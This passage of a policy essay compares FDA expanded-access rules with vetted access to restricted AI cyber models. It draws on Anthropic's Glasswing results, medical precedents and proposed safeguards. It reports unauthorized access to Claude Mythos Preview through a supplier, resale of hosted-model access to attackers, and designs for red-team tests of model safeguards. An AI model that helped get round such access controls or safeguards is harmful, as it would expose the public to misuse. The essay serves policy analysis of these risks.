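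Even 629 is a small share. In June, Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, complained that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was withholding the details. The delay was understandable then. Anthropic had reported in May that maintainers had patched 75 of 530 serious flaws, and it expected many more fixes because most of the usual 90-day repair period still lay ahead. By November the overall share was no higher. Many of the reports were recent, which explains some of the shortfall, but maintainers were also short of time, and some had asked Anthropic to slow down.

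Poor reports add to maintainers' work. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, examined 34 of Anthropic's reports and found that 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were real but of low severity. Anthropic's rate of 94% valid findings covers only those that outside firms checked. Anthropic sent 3,225 reports without that check, some because maintainers had asked for everything. Severity ratings are also a problem. Garrity found that, among flaws rated by both Claude and maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, compared with 51.3% for maintainers.

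Some of the flaws would also have been fixed anyway. Garrity counted 18 that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them, and by November the ledger listed more than 1,600 findings as duplicates. Of 442 publicly catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic, VulnCheck knows of two that attackers have exploited. At that rate, attackers would have exploited about three of the 629 fixed flaws. This is probably an underestimate, since many of the 442 became public only once a fix existed. A single flaw in common software can also expose thousands of organisations. Still, the low rate is a reason not to count every fix as a prevented attack.

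### Who did the fixing

The dashboard is weaker evidence for vetted access than it appears, because it mostly measures what Anthropic did with its own models. The company scanned open-source projects itself and sent maintainers the results. It has since turned this into a free service, described in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). Maintainers who join benefit from the strongest models without having an account that someone could steal. Where such a service is good enough, vetted access would prevent almost no additional harm.

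The results from Glasswing's partners are better evidence, but the dashboard leaves them out. The strongest example is Mozilla's repair of Firefox. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them high or critical, though Anthropic did not say how many Cloudflare had fixed. At one partner bank, the model helped stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million without any software fix.

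Mozilla could move quickly because it owned the code and employed people to change it. Businesses used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, much faster than the open-source projects, and Anthropic says this was because they were repairing their own software. A reviewer should therefore give more weight to an applicant's ability to make repairs than to the number of flaws it expects to find. Opus 4.7 was a public model, so those patches are evidence for AI-assisted defence but not for restricted access.

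OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* describes one run in which its cyber model confirmed 948 flaws in Linux that could give an ordinary user control of a computer, and wrote a patch for each. The run cost $1.2 million, or nearly $1,300 per flaw. That is cheap, but a patch protects nobody until maintainers accept it and users install it. According to Martin, the Linux kernel project patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in October, but that total doesn't show how many of those patches came from OpenAI.

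A better example of a completed repair comes from PHP, a programming language that runs many websites. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* reports that the security firm Calif used GPT-5.6 Sol to find a critical flaw in PHP under a Daybreak initiative. PHP's maintainers led the repair, while Cloudflare and others helped prepare protections before the flaw became public. Another firm, Wiz, had found the flaw independently, so the model may not have been essential. But if two firms could find it, an attacker might soon have found it too. OpenAI also had engineers from the firm Trail of Bits check every finding by hand before maintainers saw it, since its models produce many false alarms. Any estimate of what access achieves should include that skilled labour.

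These results, especially Mozilla's, support access for organisations that can repair important software. They offer much less support for access that mainly adds to other people's lists of unrepaired flaws. Such lists are dangerous if stolen, and Anthropic accepted that finding flaws quickly and patching them slowly "presents new risks". The pressure to patch quickly may increase in January 2027, when Anthropic plans to shorten its disclosure period for serious flaws to 30 days, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026).

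### The attacks of autumn 2026

On 24 November the NCSC said it had observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). This makes it harder to argue that the danger to the public is still mostly a forecast. In September, and again in early November, British officials had not yet seen exploitation rise in line with the number of flaws being found. The two findings are compatible, because the NCSC was describing faster attacks on old weaknesses, not wide use of newly discovered ones.

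The rise in attacks makes flawed software look more like a present illness and less like a risk factor, but it does not show that defenders need restricted models. The NCSC said that none of the weaknesses under attack were new. An organisation that has left a known flaw open for a year needs to install the existing fix, and a model that finds unknown flaws would not help it much. The attacks are therefore a strong reason to improve basic security, but only a modest reason to widen access to restricted models.

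They also bear on the risk of granting access. Attackers were using cheap open models, and refusing an applicant does not stop that. But some were buying access to hosted models from illegal resellers. Although the agency did not say that any restricted model had leaked this way, the existence of this market means a reviewer can't treat the theft or resale of an approved account as a remote possibility.

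Dave Chismon of the NCSC has argued that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. If so, equal access would help attackers more, which is a reason to favour access for vetted defenders over general release. The limits on defenders are also a reason to expect less from each approval, since a defender with an excellent model may still have to test every change before installing it on a system people depend on.

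### What the population comparison leaves out

Treating the public as one patient hides differences between its members. Suppose that 1,000 organisations each face a 5% yearly chance of a serious attack, so 50 attacks are expected. Access then leads to many fixes. The chance falls to 2% for the 900 organisations that install them promptly, but rises to 10% for the 100 that cannot, because attackers study the published fixes to learn where the flaws were. Access would easily pass the population test, since the expected total drops from 50 attacks to 28, even though the risk doubles for 100 organisations.

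Small clinics and town councils would probably be among the 100. A doctor could never justify harming one patient by pointing to nine others who recovered, but the population version of the test permits something close to that. The test therefore needs separate rules to protect or compensate the people who end up worse off.

Rare catastrophes also make the risks harder to weigh. The worst a drug can do to a dying patient is roughly what the disease will do anyway, but the harm from misusing a model has no such limit. A 1 in 100 chance of losing $10 million and a 1 in a million chance of losing $100 billion have the same expected cost, $100,000, but a society can recover from the smaller loss and perhaps not from the larger. The FDA requires that a drug's risks be reasonable in the context of the disease. Similarly, a reviewer could refuse access, regardless of the expected cost, when the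 worst plausible misuse would be far worse than the danger the applicant wants to reduce, unless the developer can limit what the account can do.

The chance of misuse is also much harder to measure than the chance of a side effect. If none of 80 people in an early trial has a particular side effect, researchers can be 95% confident that its true rate is below about 4%. By the same arithmetic, showing that serious misuse happens in fewer than 1 in 10,000 accounts a year would require observing about 30,000 accounts for a year without finding a single case. Developers replace their models long before a year is up. Some misuse would also go unnoticed, and attackers, unlike side effects, change their methods in response to safeguards.

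A reviewer can work around part of this gap by calculating how low the chance would have to be to justify access. For the testing firm, it was 3 in 10,000. The developer and the applicant would then have to explain how their controls keep the chance below that figure, and an outside expert could look for ways around those controls. No programme now has the records to show that it meets the 1 in 50,000 required in the outbreak example, so the case for access there would have to rest on controls that make the worst misuse impossible or at least much less harmful.

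## Rules for risks that fall on other people

Misuse of a restricted model could hurt people who neither asked for access nor agreed to the risk, even when access would prevent more harm than it causes. This is called third-party risk. It is the most serious objection to using the FDA's expanded-access conditions for AI, because the FDA wrote them mainly to protect patients. Other parts of American law do address third-party risks, including some that concern medicines.

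### The objection from consent

The objection has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Consent can justify a serious risk only to the person who gives it.
2. Expanded access relies on the patient's consent to justify the use of an unproven drug.
3. The worst harm from a misused model falls on people who have not consented.
4. An applicant's willingness to use the model therefore does little to justify access.

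The first premise is hard to dispute, but it doesn't make every risk to strangers wrong, because rules for the people who create the risk can sometimes substitute for consent. Drivers, for example, endanger pedestrians every day without asking them. Most people accept this because drivers need licences and insurance, must obey speed limits, and pay for the damage they cause, and because nearly everyone benefits from roads.

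The second premise is only partly true, because the FDA can refuse a willing patient, and the Abigail Alliance failed to change that in court. The conditions about alternatives and benefits therefore still have a purpose when the applicant's consent matters little.

The third premise is true of nearly all the cases that matter. A hospital whose engineers test its systems accepts some risk itself, because a careless test could crash those systems. But a thief who took over the engineers' account could attack any hospital.

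A scientist's willingness to accept the risk is therefore not a reason to grant access, but some exceptions for vetted users may still be acceptable if something else justifies the risk to strangers.

In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell examine approval regulation, under which a company must test a product before the government licenses it. They conclude that copying it directly would work poorly for the most advanced AI models, partly because harm may spread beyond the product's user. They also point out that the product is hard to define, that nobody can put reliable odds on some of the harms, and that many parties shape what a model does. They don't reject approval altogether, and think better testing and experience with other AI rules could overcome some of these problems.

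Carpenter and Ezell are writing about general release, but transmissible risk also matters for restricted access, because it makes limiting the number of users a weaker safeguard than it is under expanded access. When the FDA allows one patient to take a drug, the drug can normally kill no more than one person. A small AI programme has fewer accounts to steal, which makes misuse less likely, but a thief could do as much damage with one of them as with an account from a large programme.

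It would be easy to add a further premise, that medicine has no cases like this. That premise is false.

### A pig heart under expanded access

David Bennett, 57, was dying of heart failure. He had spent 48 days on a machine that did the work of his heart and lungs, and several hospitals had refused him a human heart because he had not followed medical advice in the past. The FDA authorised a heart transplant from a genetically modified pig on New Year's Eve 2021, according to University of Maryland, Baltimore's *UM Medicine Performs Historic Xenotransplantation*. "It was either die or do this transplant," Bennett said the day before surgeons there operated on 7 January 2022.

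Bennett's case easily met the FDA's usual conditions. His disease was about to kill him, he had no alternative, and he understood that the operation was unlikely to succeed. But xenotransplantation, the transplanting of living animal cells or organs into people, can carry animal viruses into a patient. A virus that adapted to the patient could spread to relatives, nurses and eventually the public, none of whom had consented to that risk.

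Doctors screened the donor pig for porcine cytomegalovirus and found none, but they detected the virus in Bennett on day 20, according to the review *Advancing cardiac xenotransplantation*. His new heart later failed, and they withdrew life support on day 60. The screening had relied on a nasal swab, which *How Does a Porcine Herpesvirus, PCMV/PRV, Induce a Xenozoonosis* calls flawed, partly because the nasal inflammation this virus causes is typical of young pigs.

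According to *Virus Safety of Xenotransplantation*, the virus undoubtedly contributed to Bennett's death, but it remains unclear whether it can infect human cells. If it can't, the people around him were in little danger from it. The FDA could not have relied on that when it authorised the operation, because the test had missed the virus. A developer that checks an applicant only once takes a similar risk that the check missed something.

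Sources disagree about which version of expanded access the FDA used in the xenotransplant case. Bobier, Hurst and Rodger (2025), in *Should Xenotransplantation Surgeries Be Authorized*, say it was the route for medical devices. *Physiological basis for xenotransplantation from genetically modified pigs to humans* describes an expanded-access IND, which would put the case under the drug rule's conditions. The second account is more likely to be correct, because federal guidance treats live animal organs as biological products and applies the IND rules to them.

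The FDA's expanded-access conditions don't mention people around the patient. The condition the doctor must assess covers only risks to the patient. The condition the FDA must assess, in the eCFR, refers to "the potential risks of the treatment use" without specifying whose, so the agency could arguably count risks to nurses or family. But the rule gives no guidance on how to weigh a nurse's safety against a dying patient's need for the treatment.

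Bobier and colleagues complain that outsiders can't tell how the FDA and the hospital protected the public, because the transplant team has not disclosed it. The same team gave a pig heart to a second patient, Lawrence Faucette, in September 2023, and he died about six weeks later. Bobier and colleagues want the FDA to be more open about how doctors monitor recipients and possibly their close contacts. The team may have taken precautions it did not disclose, but the people exposed had no way to check. People exposed to a restricted AI model are usually in the same position.

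### Precautions for a patient's contacts

The US government had written guidance on such precautions two decades earlier. The CDC's 2001 *U.S. Public Health Service Guideline on Infectious Disease Issues in Xenotransplantation* asks local committees to consider the risk to health workers, family, friends and "the community at large" before a trial begins. Patients must learn during the consent process that they are responsible for telling close contacts about possible infection. The sponsor should help them do this and offer counselling to the family.

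After the operation, the guideline sets out several kinds of protection:

- **Donation:** recipients, and contacts who may have exchanged body fluids with them, should not give blood, tissue, breast milk, eggs or sperm.
- **Isolation:** hospitals should add isolation measures when symptoms call for them, with the strictest for respiratory illness.
- **Surveillance:** doctors should follow recipients for life, even if the transplant fails and surgeons remove it. Where they know or suspect that the organ carries an infection, they should test often at first, for example after two, four and six weeks.
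- **Stored samples:** the sponsor should keep samples from the patient and the animal for 50 years, so that investigators can trace an infection nobody recognised at the time.
- **Reports:** the FDA should hear of any illness that might have come from the animal, and should pass the news to other health authorities.

Close contacts are told about the infection risk and can take some precautions. A husband can stop sharing a razor, for example, and a nurse can wear gloves. A stranger on the bus isn't told and depends on doctors catching an infection before it spreads. The guideline therefore treats people differently according to how closely they are exposed, and an AI programme could do the same. A testing firm can warn a client before searching its systems for flaws, and the client can refuse or prepare backups. But if someone steals the firm's account, the firm can't warn everyone the thief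 might use it to attack.

Lifelong surveillance is also difficult to enforce, because the guideline is only advice and people are normally free to withdraw from medical research. An AI developer can enforce monitoring more easily by making it a condition of every session and closing the account of anyone who objects, but this gives it no control over anything the user has already saved.

In October 1997, the FDA halted all trials of pig tissue after laboratory work showed that a pig retrovirus could infect human cells. Trials could not resume until sponsors had tests for the virus and better consent forms. The halt protected the public as well as patients, so a patient could not lift it by accepting the risk. A developer that discovered a new way around its model's safeguards could likewise suspend a whole access tier without accusing any particular user.

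In 2004, governments at the World Health Assembly agreed on a minimum standard for the whole field, urging countries to allow transplants from animals only under effective national regulation and surveillance (Hawthorne, Wolf and colleagues, 2026, *Global Consultation for Clinical Xenotransplantation*). By that standard, a hospital and a willing patient should not be able to arrange such a transplant on their own, though an AI developer and a willing customer can often arrange access to a model that way.

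Such precautions can loosen as evidence builds up. *Infectious Diseases and Clinical Xenotransplantation* reports no known infections among the vets, scientists and surgeons who took part in animal studies, and says ordinary hospital precautions should be adequate where pig retroviruses pose no risk. A similar record for AI would be less reassuring, because criminals adapt to safeguards.

### Drugs that can harm a fetus

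Thalidomide treats multiple myeloma (a blood cancer) and a painful complication of leprosy. A single capsule taken during pregnancy can cause severe birth defects. The patient can accept the drug's other risks for herself, but the fetus can't consent to this one.

The FDA controls such drugs through a risk evaluation and mitigation strategy (REMS), which adds conditions to a drug's use after approval. Prescribers and pharmacists must be certified to prescribe or dispense thalidomide, according to NDCList's *Thalomid Capsule*, which reproduces the label. A woman who could become pregnant must have two negative pregnancy tests before she starts, the second within 24 hours of the prescription. The label text on MedPath then requires weekly tests for a month, followed by tests every two or four weeks depending on her cycle. She must also abstain from sex with men or use two forms of contraception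 from four weeks before treatment until four weeks after it. Men who take thalidomide need precautions too, because the drug gets into semen.

Isotretinoin, an acne drug that causes birth defects, has a similar programme called iPLEDGE. Under an FDA letter to the programme, the system must confirm that the patient is enrolled and the prescriber certified before a pharmacy dispenses each prescription. A lapse by the patient, prescriber or pharmacy can therefore stop the supply. Most AI programmes rely more on the first approval. A closer copy of iPLEDGE would check at every sign-in that the user, employer and project were all still approved.

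These controls can be broader than the risk requires. NCODA (2026), an association for cancer pharmacies, objects that the programme for lenalidomide, a drug related to thalidomide, places requirements on men and on women who can't become pregnant. Connecticut has no pharmacy certified to dispense this cancer drug, so patients there must get it by post from another state. A specialty pharmacy at Yale New Haven has applied for certification several times without success.

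In February 2026 the FDA approved changes to make iPLEDGE less burdensome. NCPA's *FDA approves modifications to iPLEDGE REMS for isotretinoin* (2026) reports that prescribers may let patients take pregnancy tests at home once treatment has begun. Patients who can't become pregnant no longer have to collect each prescription within 30 days. The first tests must still take place in a medical setting, and FDA's *Questions and Answers on the iPLEDGE REMS* warns prescribers to guard against patients falsifying home results. The FDA later delayed the changes from August to 15 November to allow more testing of the computer system.

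AI developers could likewise relax a control when the risk it addresses doesn't apply. An account that can't get sensitive answers about biology doesn't need a biosafety review, just as a patient who can't become pregnant doesn't need a pregnancy test. Developers should be slower to relax a control that depends on the user's own report.

The expanded-access rule in the eCFR already covers these drugs, because it applies to approved drugs whose availability is limited by a REMS, as well as investigational ones, when the main purpose is treatment. A patient who couldn't get such a drug through its programme could therefore ask the FDA for an exception. None of the conditions mentions a fetus, but the application must describe the monitoring needed to minimise the drug's risks, and a doctor could include pregnancy tests in that description. An AI version of the rule would need to make protecting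 other people a separate condition, instead of leaving it to the applicant's plan.

Even so, thalidomide's risks are easier to control than a restricted model's. Most patients badly want to avoid harming their own child, so the programme mainly has to prevent ignorance and mistakes, whereas someone who steals an AI account wants to do harm.

### Dangerous pathogens and Schedule I drugs

Two federal systems do guard against people who intend harm. The CDC and the Department of Agriculture jointly run the Select Agent Program, which governs laboratories that hold certain dangerous pathogens and toxins, such as anthrax and Ebola virus. The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) registers scientists who study Schedule I drugs, such as heroin and LSD, which federal law classifies as having high potential for abuse and no accepted medical use. The table draws on the select-agent rules in Part 73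 of Title 42 of the Code of Federal Regulations, the Controlled Substances Act and the DEA's rules, and the criminal law on biological weapons.

| Question | Select Agent Program | Schedule I research |
|---|---|---|
| Who faces checks? | The laboratory, the official who answers for it, and everyone with access, each of whom the FBI screens. Employers must also assess the suitability of staff who handle the most dangerous agents | The lead researcher, whose qualifications and research plan go to federal health officials for review. Staff with drug felonies generally may not have access |
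| What do inspectors examine? | The building, security and biosafety plans, inventories and access records, sometimes without notice | Locked storage, order forms, inventories and records of use |
| What must users report? | Theft, loss or release, immediately, with a full report within seven days. Transfers need approval beforehand | Theft or significant loss, in writing, within one business day |
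| What does the law punish? | Possession without registration, by up to five years in prison, or by up to ten for someone the law bars from access. Other breaches can bring large fines | Poor records, by fines. Misconduct can end a registration, and illegal distribution usually carries up to 20 years in prison |

The FBI checks applicants for specific disqualifying facts, such as a serious conviction or links to terrorism, but doesn't assess whether an experiment is worth doing. For Schedule I drugs, health officials do consider the merit of the research plan, including how much of the drug the researcher needs. A rule for restricted models would need both checks, because neither an applicant's honesty nor the merit of the proposed work guarantees the other.

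The Select Agent rules also cover individuals more thoroughly than most AI programmes do. Even at a registered university, each person who handles anthrax needs separate approval, which lasts no more than three years. An AI developer that approves a company usually lets the company choose its own users. That may be acceptable for a low tier, but for the most dangerous models the developer should know who each user is, including contractors' staff.

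Neither system requires consent from a laboratory's neighbours. Congress decided the research was worth some public risk and required screening, inspection and punishment in return. AI companies can copy the screening and some of the inspection. They can't send anyone to prison, and most can do no more than close an account or sue.

Vetting has failed even with these powers behind it. In 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, an Army scientist who worked with anthrax. Ivins died before any trial, and a National Academies panel later found that the scientific evidence alone was not enough to determine where the anthrax came from. If the FBI was right, the attacker had the credentials, employer and legitimate purpose that vetters for an AI programme would look for. Congress greatly strengthened the Select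 Agent rules in 2002.

Inspections can also miss accidents. In 2015 the Defense Department discovered that Dugway Proving Ground, an Army site in Utah, had spent about a decade sending other laboratories anthrax samples that were supposed to be dead but contained live spores.

Restricted models are easier to monitor than pathogens in one respect, because every request to a hosted model leaves a record on the developer's servers. The record helps only if someone reads it and recognises what it means. By contrast, a scientist can grow a large quantity of bacteria from a sample too small to show up as missing in an inventory.

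### Unauthorised use of Mythos Preview

At least one restricted model has already reached people its developer never approved. According to Bloomberg's reporting, cited in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), a handful of users in a private online chat gained access to Claude Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group reportedly kept using the model, though not for cyberattacks, and still had access about two weeks later.

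Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorized access to Mythos through a supplier's systems. It had found no evidence that its own core systems were affected, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*.

If the account is accurate, vetting the customers was not enough, because the weak point was a supplier. Anthropic had also not shut the group out, whatever records it kept. David Lindner, a security executive at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak "was bound to happen", since thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access. He also thought China must already have the model, but offered no evidence beyond the ease of this breach.

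The episode apparently harmed nobody, but that is weak evidence that the next one will be harmless. These users seem to have acted out of curiosity, and a criminal group that got in the same way would have had the same two weeks of access.

### What could stand in for public consent

Nobody can seek consent from everyone a model might endanger. A developer or government can only offer the public some of what consent would have secured, such as protection, information, compensation and a say in the decision. Each measure below provides part of that.

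| Substitute | What it offers people at risk | What it fails to cover |
|---|---|---|
| Security duties | Fewer stolen accounts | Approved users who turn out to be dishonest |
| Logging | A chance to detect misuse and trace it | Work that looks innocent, and anything done with saved outputs |
| Incident reports | Time to protect themselves | Misuse that nobody notices or that someone hides |
| Liability and insurance | Compensation, and a reason for users to take care | Deaths, untraceable attacks and losses too large to pay |
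| Public members on the deciding body | Someone to speak for their interests | Actual agreement by the people exposed |

Current programmes are strongest on security, with rules on sign-in keys and staff devices. Those rules do not stop an approved user from misusing their access, as the FBI believed Ivins did. Logging is the main defence against such misuse, and it works better when the reviewer knows what the user said they would do. For example, a request to attack hospital software is ordinary from a firm with a hospital as a client, but alarming from one that said it tests banks.

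Incident reports are the easiest improvement to make. The DEA gives a researcher one business day to report a theft, and a similar deadline would suit a stolen AI account or a run that affected the wrong system. Even honest work can affect the wrong system. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that outside tests of its models had affected systems that weren't part of the testing. Reports should go to a government body as well as the developer, because a developer that is trying to sell access has a reason not to disclose incidents. They should also reach anyone who can still act on the warning, as the transplant guideline intends for a patient's contacts. Users who report promptly should normally keep their access, because otherwise they will learn to hide their mistakes.

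Liability makes the user or the developer pay for harm after it happens. A victim would have to prove which model the attacker used and how the attacker got it. Courts may also hesitate to hold a careless company liable for a crime that someone else chose to commit. A testing firm with $2 million in assets can't pay for $1 billion of damage, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it no reason to consider most of the harm it might cause.

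Compulsory insurance would help with that last problem. For the hypothetical testing firm, full cover would cost at least $100,000 a year at the middle estimate of the chance of misuse. The firm gains more than that from access, so it would still want the model. At the highest estimate, the premium would be at least $1 million, and the firm would drop its application without a reviewer having to refuse it. The insurer would also have a reason to inspect the firm's security.

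An insurer with so little data would probably cap the policy far below $1 billion, and victims would bear any losses above the cap. A government fund paid for by developers could cover some of those losses, though neither a fund nor an insurer can do much for people who die in an epidemic. The fund could also compensate victims who can show that an AI-assisted attack hurt them but can't show whose account was involved.

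Public members would give people at risk a say before the panel decides. Drug law requires every ethics board to have at least one member from outside the institution and one who isn't a scientist. The National Institutes of Health has long required university biosafety committees to include at least two outsiders who represent the surrounding community. A panel for restricted models might include someone from a patients' group and someone who runs computer systems for small towns. These members would be more likely than a developer's staff to ask what happens to organisations that can't install fixes quickly. They would need enough technical help to understand the answer and enough votes to influence the decision.

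Two or three panel members can't agree to a risk on behalf of millions of people. A law comes closer to public agreement, because voters can remove the politicians who pass it. The Select Agent Program is based on such a law. For restricted models, developers mostly decide how much risk the public bears, sometimes with officials who use unpublished criteria. A statute could set the acceptable level of risk openly and require the protections in the table. It would still leave out people in other countries, who have no vote in American elections but whose hospitals often run the same software.

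## Protecting the trials and evaluations that decide wider release

Under expanded access, the FDA sometimes has to turn away a patient to protect third parties. Even if the disease is serious, no alternative exists and the risks are acceptable, the agency must find that supplying the drug will not interfere with trials that could support its approval. Future patients need the results of those trials, so this non-interference condition already protects their chance of a proven treatment, although it does not protect them from injury.

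An equivalent condition for AI would protect the tests used to decide whether a restricted model, or a safer version of it, can be released more widely. It would be harder to apply, because no single test determines this the way a pivotal trial determines whether the FDA approves a drug.

### Why the FDA protects trials

In its 2009 rule, the FDA wrote that "the best form of access to a drug is full marketing approval". Approval lets any doctor prescribe the drug, whereas expanded access reaches only patients whose doctors apply and whose requests the company accepts.

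Suppose 200 people a year develop a rare disease and a trial needs 150 of them. If everyone joins, the trial fills in nine months. If 80 people a year take the drug through expanded access instead, only 120 a year remain, and the trial takes 15 months to fill. That delays approval by six months, during which about 100 people develop the disease and can't get the drug on prescription.

Patients have good reason to prefer expanded access, since it guarantees them the drug, while a trial may give them a placebo. The FDA therefore protects trials mainly by reserving expanded access for patients who can't join one. Before a company seeks access for a group of patients, the FDA also expects it to consider changing the trial's entry criteria to admit them. The eCFR condition against interfering with trials covers their "initiation" as well as their conduct and completion, so the FDA can refuse a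 programme that would take the patients needed for a trial that hasn't started.

Large programmes concern the FDA most, according to *Let It Grow*, the law firm AGG's summary of recent FDA guidance. For widespread access, the FDA can ask the company for a timetable with milestones and can halt access if development slows. A company that wants to charge for widespread access must show that its trials have enough participants to finish as planned and that development is progressing adequately.

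The FDA does not protect other companies' trials in this way, although it acknowledged in 2009 that a large programme for one drug could draw patients away from trials of a rival. A company could hardly prove that its programme would not affect a competitor's secret plans, and the FDA did not want one company to be able to block access to another's drug.

Manufacturers worry about drug supply and staffing as well as recruiting trial participants. GAO's *Investigational New Drugs* (2017), a report by the audit agency of the US Congress, describes interviews and written answers from nine manufacturers. Early in development, companies typically make only enough of a drug for each phase of its trials, so expanded access can leave a trial without enough of the drug. Small companies may also lack the staff to run trials and provide expanded access at the same time.

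Some manufacturers also feared that expanded access would produce side-effect data that was hard to interpret. Patients who get a drug this way are often sicker than those in its trials, and doctors treat them without a trial's controls. If a patient dies, it may be unclear whether the drug or the disease was the cause. The nine companies were not a representative sample, so their answers show what manufacturers worry about but not how common each worry is.

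### How often side effects have halted development

FDA officials reviewed records from 2005 to 2014 to see whether the fear about side effects was justified. They looked for commercial drugs whose development the agency had put on clinical hold because of side effects in expanded-access patients. They found two such holds among almost 11,000 requests, according to *30 Percent of Drugs Used in Expanded Access Programs are Later Approved* (Mezher, 2017). Development of both drugs later continued.

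The number of requests is a poor basis for a rate, because hundreds of requests can concern the same drug. FDA slides published by the National Academies give a better rate, based on commercial programmes, of two in 1,033 (about 0.2%). Holds for any reason affected about 8% of commercial programmes in the same period.

In November 2014 the FDA placed a partial hold on the company CytRx after a patient who had received its drug under expanded access died, according to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. But senior FDA officials think companies exaggerate the danger. In Pink Sheet's *Expanded Access Data Can Support Approval Decisions, US FDA Says*, Peter Marks called the idea that side effects in expanded-access patients could delay an approval "urban lore". His colleague Bob Temple said, "If someone near death dies, we don't attribute that to the drug."

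The records support them on that point, with two reservations. Manufacturers may have refused the riskiest requests, in which case holds would become more common if they granted more. The officials counted only holds, so their figures would not include a trial that took an extra year to recruit or ran short of the drug.

Expanded access can help a drug win approval. For dinutuximab, a treatment for a childhood cancer, the FDA relied mainly on a randomised trial of 226 patients, but it also considered safety data from 793 patients in an expanded-access study. The larger group made rare harms easier to find. A side effect that affects one patient in 300 has a 93% chance of appearing at least once among 793 patients, but only a 31% chance among the 113 who received the drug in the trial.

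Most programmes contribute much less. *Characterizing expanded access and compassionate use programs for experimental drugs* examined 398 registered programmes and found that only 2% had reported results. Some do publish in journals, and *Generating Evidence from Expanded Access Use of Rare Disease Medicines* counts more than 1,300 published expanded-access studies from 2000 to 2022. An estimated 198 cancer studies appeared from 2013 to 2020, with a median of 153 patients when case reports are excluded.

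### Convalescent plasma and tecovirimat

Even a very large programme may fail to show whether a treatment works. In April 2020, when doctors had no proven treatment for Covid-19, the FDA backed a national expanded-access programme for convalescent plasma, the antibody-rich part of blood from people who have recovered. The Mayo Clinic led the programme, and doctors gave plasma to about 94,000 hospital patients in under five months, but there was no untreated control group to compare them with.

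The programme produced useful safety data, including evidence that serious transfusion reactions were rare. But to look for a benefit, researchers could only compare patients whose plasma had more antibodies with patients whose plasma had fewer. Among about 3,000 patients, 22% of those who got the most antibodies died within 30 days, compared with 30% of those who got the fewest. Antibodies might explain the gap, but so might other differences between the patients. The comparison also could not show whether either group did better than it would have without plasma.

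Based on earlier results of this kind, the FDA authorised plasma for emergency use in August 2020. Its commissioner, Stephen Hahn, said plasma would have saved 35 of every 100 patients, then corrected himself because he had mistaken a relative difference in death rates for an absolute one.

The following year, the British RECOVERY trial settled the main question for hospital patients. It randomly assigned 11,558 patients to plasma or usual care, and 24% of each group died within 28 days. The American programme had treated about eight times as many people without answering that question. Plasma may still have been useful earlier in the illness. A later American trial of 1,181 outpatients found that early treatment cut hospital admissions from 6.3% to 2.9%, but by then doctors had other options.

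The main loss from the missing control group was therefore knowledge, along with some of the time and blood that went into an ineffective treatment. It's harder to say how much the programme delayed other research. Several American plasma trials recruited slowly while patients could get plasma outside them, but the epidemic was also moving between cities faster than researchers could open new sites.

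Tecovirimat is a similar case in a disease that is usually milder. The FDA approved this antiviral for smallpox in 2018, relying on animal studies for evidence of effectiveness because researchers could not ethically infect people. When mpox, a related disease, spread in 2022, the CDC supplied tecovirimat under expanded access, and about 7,000 Americans received it. Early patients typically reported improvement within about three days, but most people recover from mpox without an antiviral.

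Results from placebo-controlled trials came about two years later. In the Democratic Republic of the Congo, researchers found in a trial of 597 patients that tecovirimat did not heal lesions faster than a placebo. Only 1.7% of the participants died, compared with a reported national death rate of at least 3.6%. Deaths were low with or without the drug, so good hospital care was probably the reason. Without a placebo group, doctors could easily have credited the drug for the low death rate.

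A second trial, in the United States and several other countries, stopped enrolling in late 2024 after an early analysis also found no benefit. It had opened in September 2022, when cases were already falling, so expanded access was probably not the only reason it took so long. The trial gave tecovirimat to every participant with severe disease and randomly assigned only the others. Very sick patients could therefore get the drug without leaving the study, but the trial could not show whether it helped them.

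### Looking for a model's pivotal trial

A pivotal trial can decide approval because the sponsor states in advance what it will measure, such as survival after one year, and the FDA then judges the result against a legal standard. Restricted AI models have several partial counterparts to such a trial.

| Test | What it examines | Who sets the standard | Why it has no fixed endpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
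| Capability evaluation before release | Whether the model could help someone cause severe harm | Usually the developer | A high score is a reason to restrict a model, but does not show when to lift the restriction |
| Test of safeguards | Whether attackers can get dangerous help from the public version | Usually the developer | A new method of attack can overturn an old result |
| Government review | What a model with strong cyber abilities can do | Government, using a classified benchmark | It lasts up to 30 days, however much remains uncertain |
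| Staged release | What happens as more people use the model | The developer | The developer may widen access without a stated test to pass |

The government's review also takes place early, before the developer releases the model to "trusted partners". It therefore has more influence over who gets early access than over when access becomes general. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the arrangement because the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard for which models to review and decides which ones meet it. The paper proposes that federally funded research centres, which don't depend on developers for money, assess the evaluation standards. Government agencies would still make the final decision.

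Tests of safeguards are the closest AI equivalent to a pivotal trial. Anthropic released a public model of the Mythos class in June 2026 only once it had safeguards it considered adequate. The model's underlying abilities were still dangerous, so wider release depended on whether the safeguards worked.

A patient under expanded access takes the same drug that the trial is testing, but a vetted user with reduced refusals uses a version of the model without some of its safeguards. That user's work can reveal what the model can do, but not how well the public version would resist an attacker.

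Developers could still give these tests an endpoint. For example, a developer might announce that it will release a model only if ten skilled teams, given 100 hours each, all fail to get a complete answer to any of 50 dangerous requests. Passing would not show that the model will stay secure, because attackers might find a new method a month later. But outsiders could check whether the developer had met its own standard or changed it after seeing the results.

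### How early access could disrupt the tests

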